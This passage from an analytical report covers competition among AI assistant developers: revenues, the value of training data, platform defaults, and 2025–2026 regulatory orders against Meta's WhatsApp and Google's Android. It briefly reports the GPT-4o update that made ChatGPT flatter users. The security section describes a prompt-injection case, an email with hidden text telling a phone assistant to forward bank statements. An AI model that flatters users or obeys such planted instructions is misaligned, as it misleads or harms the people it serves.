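| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, third quarter | 44 |
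| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter | 68 |
| Alphabet's planned capital spending in 2026 | up to 205 |

A default worth $1 billion would pay for about three weeks of Anthropic's research computing, and one worth $10 billion for six to eight months. Money from a default could therefore matter, but only if its users bring the assistant's owner far more money than ChatGPT's free users bring OpenAI.

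The spending in the last row, which Fortune reported in October 2026, covers more than AI models. Alphabet's data centers also run search and YouTube, and it rents some of them to other companies, including Anthropic. Alphabet can spend on this scale because it already earns so much from search advertising. Owning a platform therefore helps Google build frontier models, but mainly through profits it was making before Gemini existed. If regulators stopped Google from preinstalling Gemini now, it would still earn nearly all of those profits.

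Nor is money enough, since Apple and Microsoft are both immensely rich and still rely on other developers' models.

### More revenue from fewer users

Anthropic is the clearest exception to the idea that a developer needs a large consumer audience. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude each week in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini. But Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's.

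Accounting explains part of the gap. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But Anthropic's revenue grew too fast for accounting to explain, from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Most of them reach Claude by connecting their own software to its API, or through tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When it announced a funding round, Anthropic (2026) said that more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year in February, up from a dozen two years earlier. A programmer or IT department that spends this much compares products carefully, and the assistant that opens from a phone's power button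 has little influence on the choice.

OpenAI's revenue is also shifting toward businesses. Friar said its business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while consumer revenue grew by 20%. Businesses must therefore have supplied about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase, even though ChatGPT gained 22 million paying users in the same three months.

But businesses also buy through platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud services, where many companies already run their software and have a contract. For a corporate buyer, this is a little like finding an app already on the phone. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, Friar said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had held the company back, and that Anthropic had shown her how well selling through several clouds works. She expects such deals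 to help OpenAI a great deal in 2027. So Anthropic did without an operating system, but it got distribution from companies that compete with it.

### What users' conversations add to training

Users might also help a developer improve its models. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a 2023 Brookings Institution working paper, Vipra and Korinek counted training on conversations as a network effect but judged it minor next to the savings from spreading training costs over more customers. The evidence developers have published since then is mixed.

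The easiest data to collect from users is their opinion of an answer, but training on it can make a model worse. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI updated the model behind it, GPT-4o, using a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The model began to flatter people and agree with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the new signal had weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

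People also give feedback without pressing a button, by rephrasing a question or complaining about the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried training models on such replies from two large public conversation datasets. The training improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. How useful the feedback was depended much on how clear the person's first request had been.

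Feedback is more useful when it is immediate and hard to misread. Cursor, which makes a code editor, records whether programmers accept its suggested edits and uses that data to train the model that makes them. In September 2025 it reported that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Usage data therefore improved the model, though only for one narrow task, and Cursor got the data from a product that programmers chose to install.

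Logs from agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, could be more valuable than chat logs. They record every step and often show whether the task succeeded, such as whether a program ran or crashed. But developers can create tasks with checkable results themselves. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. One version's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70% without any user feedback.

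User logs should therefore matter most for work that nobody can check automatically and that a developer would find hard to imitate, such as the way a hospital hands over patients at the end of a shift. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that the businesses that do this work usually own the data, so a developer has to win them as customers or partners first.

#### Where more data stops helping

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why a giant audience may add little. Suppose one assistant has 10 million conversations a week and another has a billion, and both make a certain mistake once in 10,000 conversations. The larger developer sees it 100,000 times a week and the smaller one 1,000 times, which is probably enough to find the cause. If the mistake happens only once in 100 million conversations, the larger developer sees it ten times a week and the smaller one about once every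 ten weeks. The extra users help only with rare mistakes, which fits the small gains in Bing's logs.

Rare cases may become more important as agents take on more responsibility. An agent that pays invoices needs to handle the occasional invoice that arrives twice in different currencies, and a developer cannot easily invent every such case in advance. Platform owners could also use data that others lack, such as which buttons people press inside other companies' apps, if the law and their own privacy promises allow it.

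AI companies can't freely train on much of the best data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but it left its business customers out of the change. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data either, unless they agree. So the customers who bring in most of Anthropic's revenue contribute little to its training data, while ChatGPT's free users contribute a lot of data and hardly any money. Revenue and data mostly come from different people, although the entrenchment argument assumes they arrive together.

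Google also has data that does not depend on Gemini's popularity. Singh, writing for Bloomberg Government, counts the publishers' pages collected for its search index among Google's advantages in AI. Vipra and Korinek thought privately held data would become more valuable as the public supply ran short, and cited a forecast that developers would use up all the professionally edited text on the internet by 2024. Models have improved enormously since then, partly through training on problems that computers generate and check. As Vipra and Korinek expected, this training needs more computing power, so developers now make up for some of the shortage of data by paying for more computing.

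No frontier developer seems to have published a comparison of the same model with and without training on its users' conversations. The evidence so far supports a modest benefit from this training that differs by task, and the evidence is weakest for the everyday chat that a phone's default assistant attracts.

### When a platform owner buys its model

Under Apple's agreement with Google, Apple distributes the model and Google builds it. Apple, which has more than a billion devices in use, planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom version of Gemini, Bloomberg reported in November 2025. That is about a twentieth of what Google paid Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine on its devices.

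The $1 billion is about half a percent of what Alphabet planned to invest in 2026, so it barely affects Google. If Apple's description of its privacy design is right, Google doesn't receive users' conversations either. So one of the most valuable defaults in the world gives Google very little of the money or data it needs to train its next model. Google may benefit in other ways, for instance if app makers test their products against Gemini first, or if other phone makers take Apple's choice as a recommendation.

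A contract of this size would equal about 2.6 times Anthropic's 2024 revenue, but only 1.5% of its annualized revenue in late 2026. A platform owner can therefore pick a winner most easily while developers are small, and the three or four largest no longer are. Such a contract could still decide whether investors take an interest in a new developer. Bloomberg reported in mid-2025 that Apple was also considering models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least three companies, all already at the frontier, had a chance at the contract.

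Singh doubts that Apple would ever switch. In the search case, evidence showed that even an offer of all of Bing's search revenue would not have persuaded Apple to leave Google. But Google paid Apple for search, so Apple stood to lose billions if a weaker engine earned less from each query, whereas Apple pays for Gemini and would save money by switching to a cheaper model that does the job. The work of fitting a new model to Siri and the risk of breaking features that people rely on could still keep it from switching.

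When a buyer wants several suppliers, as Microsoft does for Copilot, a developer can win part of the work. OpenAI's exclusive agreement with Microsoft's Azure gave it money and customers when it needed them, but later limited where it could sell. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue in 2026.

A court may soon look at whether such a contract shuts out competing developers. X and xAI, Elon Musk's companies, accuse Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to build ChatGPT into the iPhone and bury assistants such as Grok. Pascarella and Hasskamp (2026) report in *Apple, AI, and the Fight for Consumer Choice* that a federal court in Texas refused to dismiss the case and that the trial is due in January 2027. They also say that Apple's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets could delay a device that OpenAI is developing to replace the iPhone. If the device succeeds, OpenAI will go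 from being an independent developer to owning a platform.

### The natural-monopoly argument after three years

Vipra and Korinek expect concentration mainly because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs little, so the cost per answer falls as a developer gains customers. This reason has nothing to do with phones. Training one general model that can both plan a holiday and check computer code is also cheaper than training a separate model for each task. The first companies in the market also get chips, data and engineers before anyone else. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could, like a city's water pipes. They expected one or a few leading producers, with lively competition among the companies behind them.

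The argument can be put as simple arithmetic. Let *R* be what customers spend on frontier models in a year, *m* the share left after the cost of serving them, and *F* what one developer must spend each year to keep up. If developers split the market equally, the number that can cover their costs is

n = m · R / F

If annual spending on AI is $100 billion, 80% of it is left after serving costs, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier, the market can support four developers. These are invented round numbers, though they are not far from the scale of Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts. The number of developers stays at four if spending and training costs both grow tenfold, but falls to two if only training costs double.

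Rising training costs have not yet produced a monopoly because the market has grown too. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and Anthropic now spends more than a hundred times that each year on research computing. This comparison overstates the increase, because the GPT-4 figure probably leaves out trial runs. Anthropic's revenue also rose more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. But training costs cannot keep rising at the old pace. Vipra and Korinek mention a projection that, at that pace, the cost would exceed US GDP by 2036.

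In mid-2023 they counted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the leading developers. The same three make the strongest public models in late 2026, so the group has stayed small, as they predicted. A looser count that includes developers just behind these three would add Meta, Musk's SpaceXAI, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, making eight or more.

The prediction was less accurate about the advantage of being first. OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023, by use and by valuation, but Anthropic passed it in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Three strong companies that keep overtaking each other are far from a monopoly, even if each is very hard for outsiders to challenge.

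#### Computing, engineers and what holds concentration back

Computing power probably limits entry more than users do. Anthropic said it pays much more for computing under short-term agreements than under multi-year contracts. To get the lower price, a company has to commit enormous sums far ahead. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion by the end of September 2026, according to Nolan, and a new developer without its sales could hardly sign such contracts.

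Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. At least $390 billion of its cloud commitments were to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Google sells Anthropic computing power, owns part of it, resells its models and competes with it through Gemini. Besanson's model of a supplier that slows down a competing app applies here too, but Google and Amazon also profit when Anthropic does well. Rijo points out that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded more income from its stake in Anthropic than from advertising. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), business partners of this kind mostly hold shares without votes, which keeps them from running the company, but a supplier can still have influence without a vote.

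Engineers who can build frontier models are also scarce, and they rarely leave a leading developer for a weaker one without a large raise. Vipra and Korinek's list of prominent developers in 2023 included Inflection AI, which Microsoft and Nvidia had funded. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier for reasons other than a lack of access to phones.

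Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, make entrenchment less likely. The best of them, mostly Chinese, were some months behind the leading models in late 2026. A phone maker or an office-software company can build an assistant on one without negotiating with a frontier developer, so the leaders cannot charge much for ordinary work. The leaders also compete with each other on price. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and Anthropic said that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Open-weight models do less to help anyone reach the frontier, because a company still has to pay for the next round of training.

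Users could matter even less if AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as using AI to speed up AI development, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails. Vipra and Korinek predicted that models able to improve themselves would give a lasting lead only to companies that invest even more up front. Such a company would need computing power and a strong internal model, and customers would matter mostly as a source of cash.

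### Outside investors and the bills ahead

For now, investors supply much of that cash. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent more than $2 for each dollar it earned. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had delayed a stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

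Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still held about $132 billion. In February its investors valued it at $380 billion, and in May Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion in funding at a valuation of $965 billion. Gemini's place on Android phones does not seem to have deterred these investors, which supports Judge Mehta's view of AI developers' finances.

Investors pay because they expect customers later, though, and developers will owe the money even if those customers don't come. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its latest pace. It owes about $378 billion more by the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. As of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can cut their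 use or leave with little notice.

Anthropic could pay the first year's bill from its savings and a credit line, which together stood at $146.6 billion in September. After that, its revenue needs to grow by about 70% to cover the computing payments alone. This is plausible, since revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter. But a developer in this position cannot afford to lose a large group of customers for several years.

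OpenAI is more exposed to defaults because half its revenue comes from consumers. If platform owners' assistants took a fifth of that business, OpenAI would lose $1 billion in revenue a quarter. Before any savings on computing, its quarterly loss would grow by 9%, from $10.9 billion to $11.9 billion. Investors willing to cover the smaller loss would probably cover the larger one. But they might decide that the growth they had paid for was not coming, and a fall in OpenAI's valuation could cost it more than the lost subscriptions.

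If investors pulled back from the whole industry, platform owners would have the advantage. OpenAI would have had to cut its spending by about half to cover it with third-quarter revenue, while Alphabet could have kept funding Gemini from search advertising.

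## Regulators' findings and orders on AI assistants since 2025

Competition authorities have acted before it is clear whether investors will keep funding independent developers. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Italy, Brazil and the European Union each ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants, and the European Commission told Google to give rival assistants access to Android's system functions.

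These orders rest on less proof than the Microsoft and Google judgments. An authority that opens an investigation only suspects a breach. A statement of objections sets out its provisional case, which the company can answer. If the conduct looks illegal "at first sight" and could do damage that a later ruling cannot repair, the authority can impose interim measures, which are orders that apply while it investigates. Only a final decision establishes that a company broke the law, and the Commission has not reached one on WhatsApp.

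### How Meta closed WhatsApp

Meta used to encourage AI companies to offer chatbots on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, the interface that airlines and shops use to message their customers. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) describes this history in its interim decision of December 2025. Luzia, an assistant made by the Spanish company Factoría Elcano, launched on WhatsApp in April 2023. Elcano said it paid Meta about $5,000 a month for its messages at first and more than $1 million a month a little over a year later. In November 2024 Meta made messages of this kind free for all businesses, including those that used AI. ChatGPT launched on WhatsApp that December, and Meta added its own assistant in March 2025.

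On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar AI companies from the WhatsApp API if an assistant was the main thing they offered. The terms let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which companies that covered. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. The ban applied immediately to new chatbots and from January 15, 2026 to existing ones. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said only Meta AI was left on WhatsApp after that date (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). WhatsApp users lost ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, along with smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke.

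The Italian case began in July 2025, when the Italian Competition Authority (2025) accused Meta of "imposing" its assistant on WhatsApp's users. It feared that users would become dependent on Meta AI as its answers drew on more of their information. The authority added the new terms to the case in November. In December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms in Italy because they could cause serious and irreparable harm while the investigation continued (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025).

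### What happened to users who had to move

The Italian decision contains some of the best available evidence on how people react when an assistant leaves an app they already use. In 2024 Elcano tried to move users of its assistant Luzia from WhatsApp to its own app, and Luzia's monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. Elcano expected to keep at most half of its WhatsApp users after Meta's ban, and fewer than a fifth in its most pessimistic forecast.

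OpenAI similarly told the authority that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that nearly all of them used it only there. When OpenAI urged them to install the ChatGPT app, only a very small share installed it and started using it.

Both companies wanted the authority to act against Meta, and the authority relied on their accounts before completing a full investigation. Still, Elcano's experience in 2024 predates the dispute, and its users had to take an extra step to keep a product they had already chosen. Evidently, an assistant that people reach through someone else's app can lose half its audience when they have to take that step.

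It is harder to say how much those users lost. People who would not install a free app may not have cared much about ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that WhatsApp was especially useful to people with little technical experience or a poor connection, for whom a separate app is a bigger obstacle. Each explanation could be true of some users.

The authority also compared daily use of the two assistants on WhatsApp in Italy in November 2025. Between 500,000 and 1 million people used Meta AI each day, and between 50,000 and 500,000 used ChatGPT. The authority published only ranges to protect business secrets, so Meta AI could have had anywhere from about as many users as ChatGPT to twenty times as many. Meta AI's place in the search bar probably helped, but these figures don't measure how much.

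Internal documents suggest that both companies took distribution seriously. An OpenAI planning document from June 2025 listed countering "Meta's distribution advantage" as one purpose of the WhatsApp service. In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors he doubted people would use several assistants for exactly the same things, and he expected an assistant's memory of its user to matter more over time. If he is right, the first assistant to gain a person's trust has an advantage, although users can now copy a memory from one assistant to another quite easily.

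Losing access to WhatsApp was a small setback for OpenAI, which said ChatGPT had reached tens of millions of people there. In August 2026 OpenAI was earning roughly $1 a year in advertising per free user, so even 50 million of them would bring in only about $50 million a year, compared with total revenue of $10 billion in a single quarter.

The ban was far more serious for Poke, which its American maker, The Interaction Company of California, designed to work inside messaging apps. Interaction said that a separate app would lose most of its users and that the ban would make it harder to raise money. Neither Interaction nor Elcano is a frontier developer, so their evidence is stronger on who will sell assistants than on who will train the most capable models.

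### The Commission's order against Meta

The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta its objections in February. Meta answered on March 2 and replaced the ban with a fee two days later, according to a later Commission notice. In April the Commission sent further objections. Ribera said charging a fee with "a similar effect" did not change the Commission's preliminary view, as European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta's antitrust breach* reported.

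The European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta on June 9, 2026, giving it five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, including free access to WhatsApp, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The measures last until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue.

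Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no figures, as Chan (2026) noted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. As a rough illustration, if Meta charged one cent per answer and a person received five answers a day, the developer would owe Meta about $18 a year for that person. That is slightly more than the roughly $17 OpenAI earns from an average weekly user, and the developer would still have to pay for computing. The same fee can seem trivial to an airline confirming a booking.

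Even so, a fee does not necessarily shut rivals out. Luzia grew quickly while it was paying Meta, and the free period had lasted less than a year when the terms changed. The Commission therefore restored the most generous terms chatbots had ever had on WhatsApp. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would make European companies that pay for the service subsidize OpenAI and other very large firms. A lower fee that covered Meta's costs would have answered that complaint. OpenAI had offered to share the cost of the infrastructure before the ban took effect, but told the Italian authority that its request had been unsuccessful.

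Meta also argued that assistants do not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in the full decision, which it published in October, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp is stronger economically than legally. The Italian proceedings showed that Claude, Gemini and Grok were never on WhatsApp, and ChatGPT kept growing after it left. But the Commission described the API as infrastructure that Meta had developed for other companies and had previously opened to them. In a 2025 case about Google's in-car system, Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that refusing access to such a platform can be illegal even if a rival could survive without it. It can be enough that access would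 make the rival's product more attractive to consumers. A dominant company has more freedom to keep others out of something it built only for its own use.

### Where the WhatsApp cases stand

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, but a company can ask the court to suspend it. The Commission's main investigation continues.

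Italy's authority closed its case in June 2026 because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy (Armellini (2026), in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the terms. A court blocked that order within weeks, but CADE's tribunal restored it in March while the investigation continued. Meta then offered rivals paid access in Brazil too.

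The Commission's order covers rivals' access but not Meta's tying of its own assistant to WhatsApp, so Meta AI keeps its place in the app's search bar. Italy's original complaint was about that placement, but neither authority ordered Meta to change it.

### What Google must open on Android

For Android, the European Commission used a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which already requires Google to give other companies the same access to Android's functions as its own services have. In January 2026 the Commission began a specification proceeding to spell out what Google must do to meet this duty. It issued two decisions on July 16, 2026, one on Android and one on search data. Both bind Google, but neither finds that Google broke the law or imposes a fine, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

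The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes the eleven functions the Android decision covers, along with five for which Google may require an assistant to pass a certification check.

| Function | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Open when the user holds it down | No |
| Wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
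| Data that apps store on the phone | Search it in one place | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions inside apps | Send a message or schedule a meeting, including through Gmail and Google Calendar | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate another app in the background as a person would | Yes |
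| System settings | Change the brightness or turn off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone as fast as Google's services can | No |
| Its own on-device models | Install and run them on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background work | Finish tasks while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. It cannot require an assistant to be the phone's default before giving it access, or add needless steps and settings. When Gemini gets a new capability within one of these functions, rivals must get it at the same time. Users still have to agree before an assistant can use their data or control their apps.

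The Commission's text requires the changes in Android 18, the next major version, and no later than August 1, 2027, though press reports have given different dates. Google has until August 1, 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) gives the 2028 date for wake words in general, but it applies only to this simultaneous use. The Commission's April draft had set deadlines in early 2027.

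Google began the final switch from Google Assistant to Gemini in September 2026, so Gemini will have been on many phones for almost a year before rivals get equal access. That delay helps Google if users form habits quickly. But by the time rivals get access, more people will probably be using assistants to carry out tasks, which is when system functions matter most.

The later requirement on wake words may be especially important, because using a second assistant takes almost no extra effort if a user can call Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude by name. In most of the economic models, that reduces a platform owner's gain from tying. The Commission left phone makers free to choose a default assistant and to sell that position, so Google can still pay to have its assistant on the home button while users call a rival by name.

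The search decision could also help AI assistants, because chatbots that offer search can qualify for the anonymized data that Google must share with other search engines from January 2027. The data covers rankings, queries, clicks and views, according to BTW Media, and companies can use it only to develop and improve search services. Google does not have to share its algorithms or conversations with Gemini, and it can charge for the data under a formula set by the Commission.

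This data could help an assistant find better web pages when it answers questions about today's news. But Allcott and colleagues estimated that all of Google's click data would improve Bing's results only slightly, and the decision does not let developers use the data to train a general model. The decision will therefore probably have little effect on who can build frontier models.

### Security, and who checks the rivals

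Google challenged both decisions in court in September 2026. It objects to handing over people's searches without enough anonymization, knowledge or consent, and argues that the Android order would "weaken vital security protections", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also says Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The General Court will hear the challenge (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

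The privacy concern about search data is serious because queries can identify someone even without a name attached. For example, a person might search for their own street, employer and illness in one afternoon. The Commission's method removes identifying information in several stages, and Google can assess a company for serious security or data-protection risks before sharing data with it. How well the anonymization works is a technical question that Google's appeal cannot settle in the abstract. The Commission has reserved the right to change the method if independent tests find problems.

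An assistant that can read messages and operate other apps on a phone can do a great deal of damage if somebody tricks it. For example, a stranger could send an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to forward the user's bank statements. An assistant that only summarizes the email might repeat the instruction, but one that can also open the banking app and send messages might carry it out. Apple cited this kind of danger to justify keeping its new Siri out of the EU. The next day, the Commission rejected Apple's account of the delay, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

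The Commission is requiring a certification process for AI assistants on Android. Google must publish draft rules by February 1, 2027, and final rules by May 1, when it must also start accepting applications. Google or an independent certifier then has four weeks to decide on each application. An assistant submitted on the first day should, if it passes, be certified about two months before the August deadline.

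*Keeping the Gate* objects that this certification scheme puts Google in charge of approving its competitors. Google writes the criteria, approves the independent certifiers and can revoke a certificate. Some of the criteria are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of AI agents. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a platform owner could not choose which companies benefit from interoperability.

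Some check is still sensible, since users cannot judge whether an assistant will resist a hidden instruction. But Google has the same conflict of interest as Apple, and the five functions that need certification include most of what lets an assistant act as an agent. Google would be easier to trust if Gemini had to pass the same tests and an independent body published the results. *Keeping the Gate* also criticizes the Commission for reducing the number of progress reports Google must routinely publish, which gives competitors less chance to notice problems early.

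### Lawsuits and inquiries over Siri and Copilot

The court has made no findings yet in the lawsuit that X and xAI brought against Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's place in Siri. The judge refused to dismiss the case, which means only that the complaint describes a possible violation. Apple has replied that the deal was not exclusive.

Since xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, Apple has turned to Google's Gemini for the new Siri. This weakens the claim that Apple's deal with OpenAI still keeps rivals off the iPhone, though xAI could seek compensation for past harm. The trial, due in January 2027, could produce useful evidence either way, such as how many iPhone owners turned on the ChatGPT extension and how many of them later subscribed.

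Copilot has so far drawn more inquiries than findings. In the most specific case, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft under consumer law in October 2025. Microsoft had added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for individuals and families, and raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they had to accept the new price or cancel. They could also keep their old plan without Copilot at the old price, but Microsoft offered this option only to people who had started to cancel. In November 2025, Microsoft apologized and offered refunds.

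The case concerns misleading statements, so a ruling against Microsoft would not establish that the bundle harmed rivals. But it shows how a product can technically be available separately while most customers believe they have to buy the bundle. In a tying case, an option that appears only on the cancellation page would hardly count as a real way to get the main product alone.

Other authorities are at an earlier stage. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission was asking Microsoft's competitors about the company's licensing and how it bundles AI and security software with Windows and Office. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority said in March that it would investigate Microsoft's position in business software, including Copilot. The investigation could lead to special rules of conduct for Microsoft. In the EU, Microsoft settled the Teams case in September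 2025 by promising to sell Office packages without Teams at a lower price. That promise does not cover Copilot, but the Commission could use it as a model if it decides that Copilot needs the same treatment.

### Matching remedies to practices

Each remedy deals with only one or two of the ways a platform owner can favor its own assistant, and the evidence is much better for some remedies than for others.

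| Remedy | Practice it addresses | Where authorities have used it | Evidence that it would help rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to system functions | Reserving functions for the owner's assistant | Android in the EU | Gemini's near-exclusive access is well documented; nobody has yet measured what equal access does to use |
| Access to a messaging app | Shutting rivals out of the app | WhatsApp | Luzia lost at least half its monthly users when it tried to move them |
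| Ban on exclusive contracts | Paying distributors to carry nothing else | Google in the US | Strong evidence that exclusivity kept search rivals out; the richest bidder can still buy the default |
| Unbundling | Including the assistant in the price of a suite or system | Teams and Windows Media Player in the EU | Very few buyers took Windows without the player at the same price |
| Data sharing | Keeping data that exclusive contracts helped to collect | Google search in the US and EU | Small gains in the Bing study |
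| Choice screen | Setting the owner's product as the default | Browsers and search in the EU | Usually moves a few percent of the market at most |

Unbundling probably needs a price difference to work, which the media player remedy lacked and the hidden Australian plan offered. If Microsoft had to show every customer the price with and without Copilot, it would quickly learn how many people want Copilot enough to pay for it. Free phone assistants have no price to separate out, so regulators have to rely on access and default rules.

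Choice screens could also work better for assistants once rivals have equal access to the phone's functions. Choosing ChatGPT for the power button is of little use if ChatGPT then cannot set an alarm or read the calendar, so it was reasonable for the Commission to start with the functions. It has not dealt with the other obstacle found in the search experiments, that people underrated products they had not tried. Letting users try each assistant for a few weeks before choosing would address that, but no regulator has ordered anything like this for AI.

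These remedies make it easier for existing developers to reach customers. They don't affect the price of computing power or Google's ability to fund Gemini with search profits, and they do little for a company that cannot afford to train a frontier model.

### Should regulators have waited?

The International Center for Law & Economics warns that rules written for a fast-moving market can steer it. The Commission's eleven functions describe how a phone assistant worked in 2026. If people come to prefer assistants in glasses or earphones, Google's engineers will have spent a year working on access that few people use. The duty to share each new capability immediately also reduces Google's reward for inventing one, because Google would lose its head start, though it would still gain from a better Android.

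Regulation may already have harmed users in Europe by delaying Siri AI, though whether the law required the delay is disputed. A company that expects a strict reading of its duties may hold back features that users would have liked. Requiring equal access for rivals does not increase competition if the company withholds the feature from everyone.

Access rules may also favour established AI companies over start-ups. OpenAI could start using a wake word for ChatGPT immediately, while a start-up would have to pay for certification and still persuade people to install its app. Ribera responds that the rules do not depend on a company's size or nationality, and that half of those who complained about WhatsApp were American AI companies. Even if OpenAI benefits most, a strong rival to Google is worth having, but it would not prove that the market had become open to newcomers.

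Ribera argues that authorities should act early because they were too slow in earlier digital markets. The Microsoft settlement, for example, came too late to help Netscape. She says a market can tip, meaning that nearly everyone settles on one product, before an ordinary investigation ends.

That argument is stronger for WhatsApp than for Android. The WhatsApp order requires Meta to resume an earlier practice, and Meta can start charging again if it wins, whereas a small company that runs out of money in the meantime cannot be revived. The Android order requires new engineering and opens functions that are harder to close once apps and users rely on them. However, it gives Google about a year to do the work, and rivals cannot overcome the lack of access to those reserved functions by building better assistants. The weakest part of Ribera's case is the claim of urgency for the market as a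 whole, since ChatGPT and Claude both grew rapidly while Meta AI had WhatsApp to itself.

### Assistants that the law may miss

The Digital Markets Act applies only to particular services of companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. For Google, the Commission's July 2026 notice lists Search, Google Play, Maps, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Shopping and advertising, but not Gemini. The Commission could reach Gemini only because it runs on Android and competes there with other assistants. The same rule would not require Google to open Gemini's website to others, or require any developer to open an assistant that runs mainly in a browser.

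The EU's Digital Markets Act lists "virtual assistants" among the services it can cover, but lawmakers wrote the definition with products like the old Siri in mind. The definition covers software that handles requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot that books a taxi fits that description fairly well, but one that only explains a tax form may not.

A service normally qualifies for designation if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough. ChatGPT could easily meet the first threshold, but who counts as a business user of an assistant is less clear, since a hotel may appear in its answers without having signed up for anything. The Commission can also designate a smaller service after a market investigation, but that takes time.

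The gap matters most if assistants become the place where people choose other products. The Act bars Google from favoring its own hotel service in Search, but an undesignated assistant could recommend its owner's service every time. A law that opens phones to ChatGPT but lets ChatGPT shut out others would help OpenAI catch up with the platform owners, and could then leave it with some of the same power.

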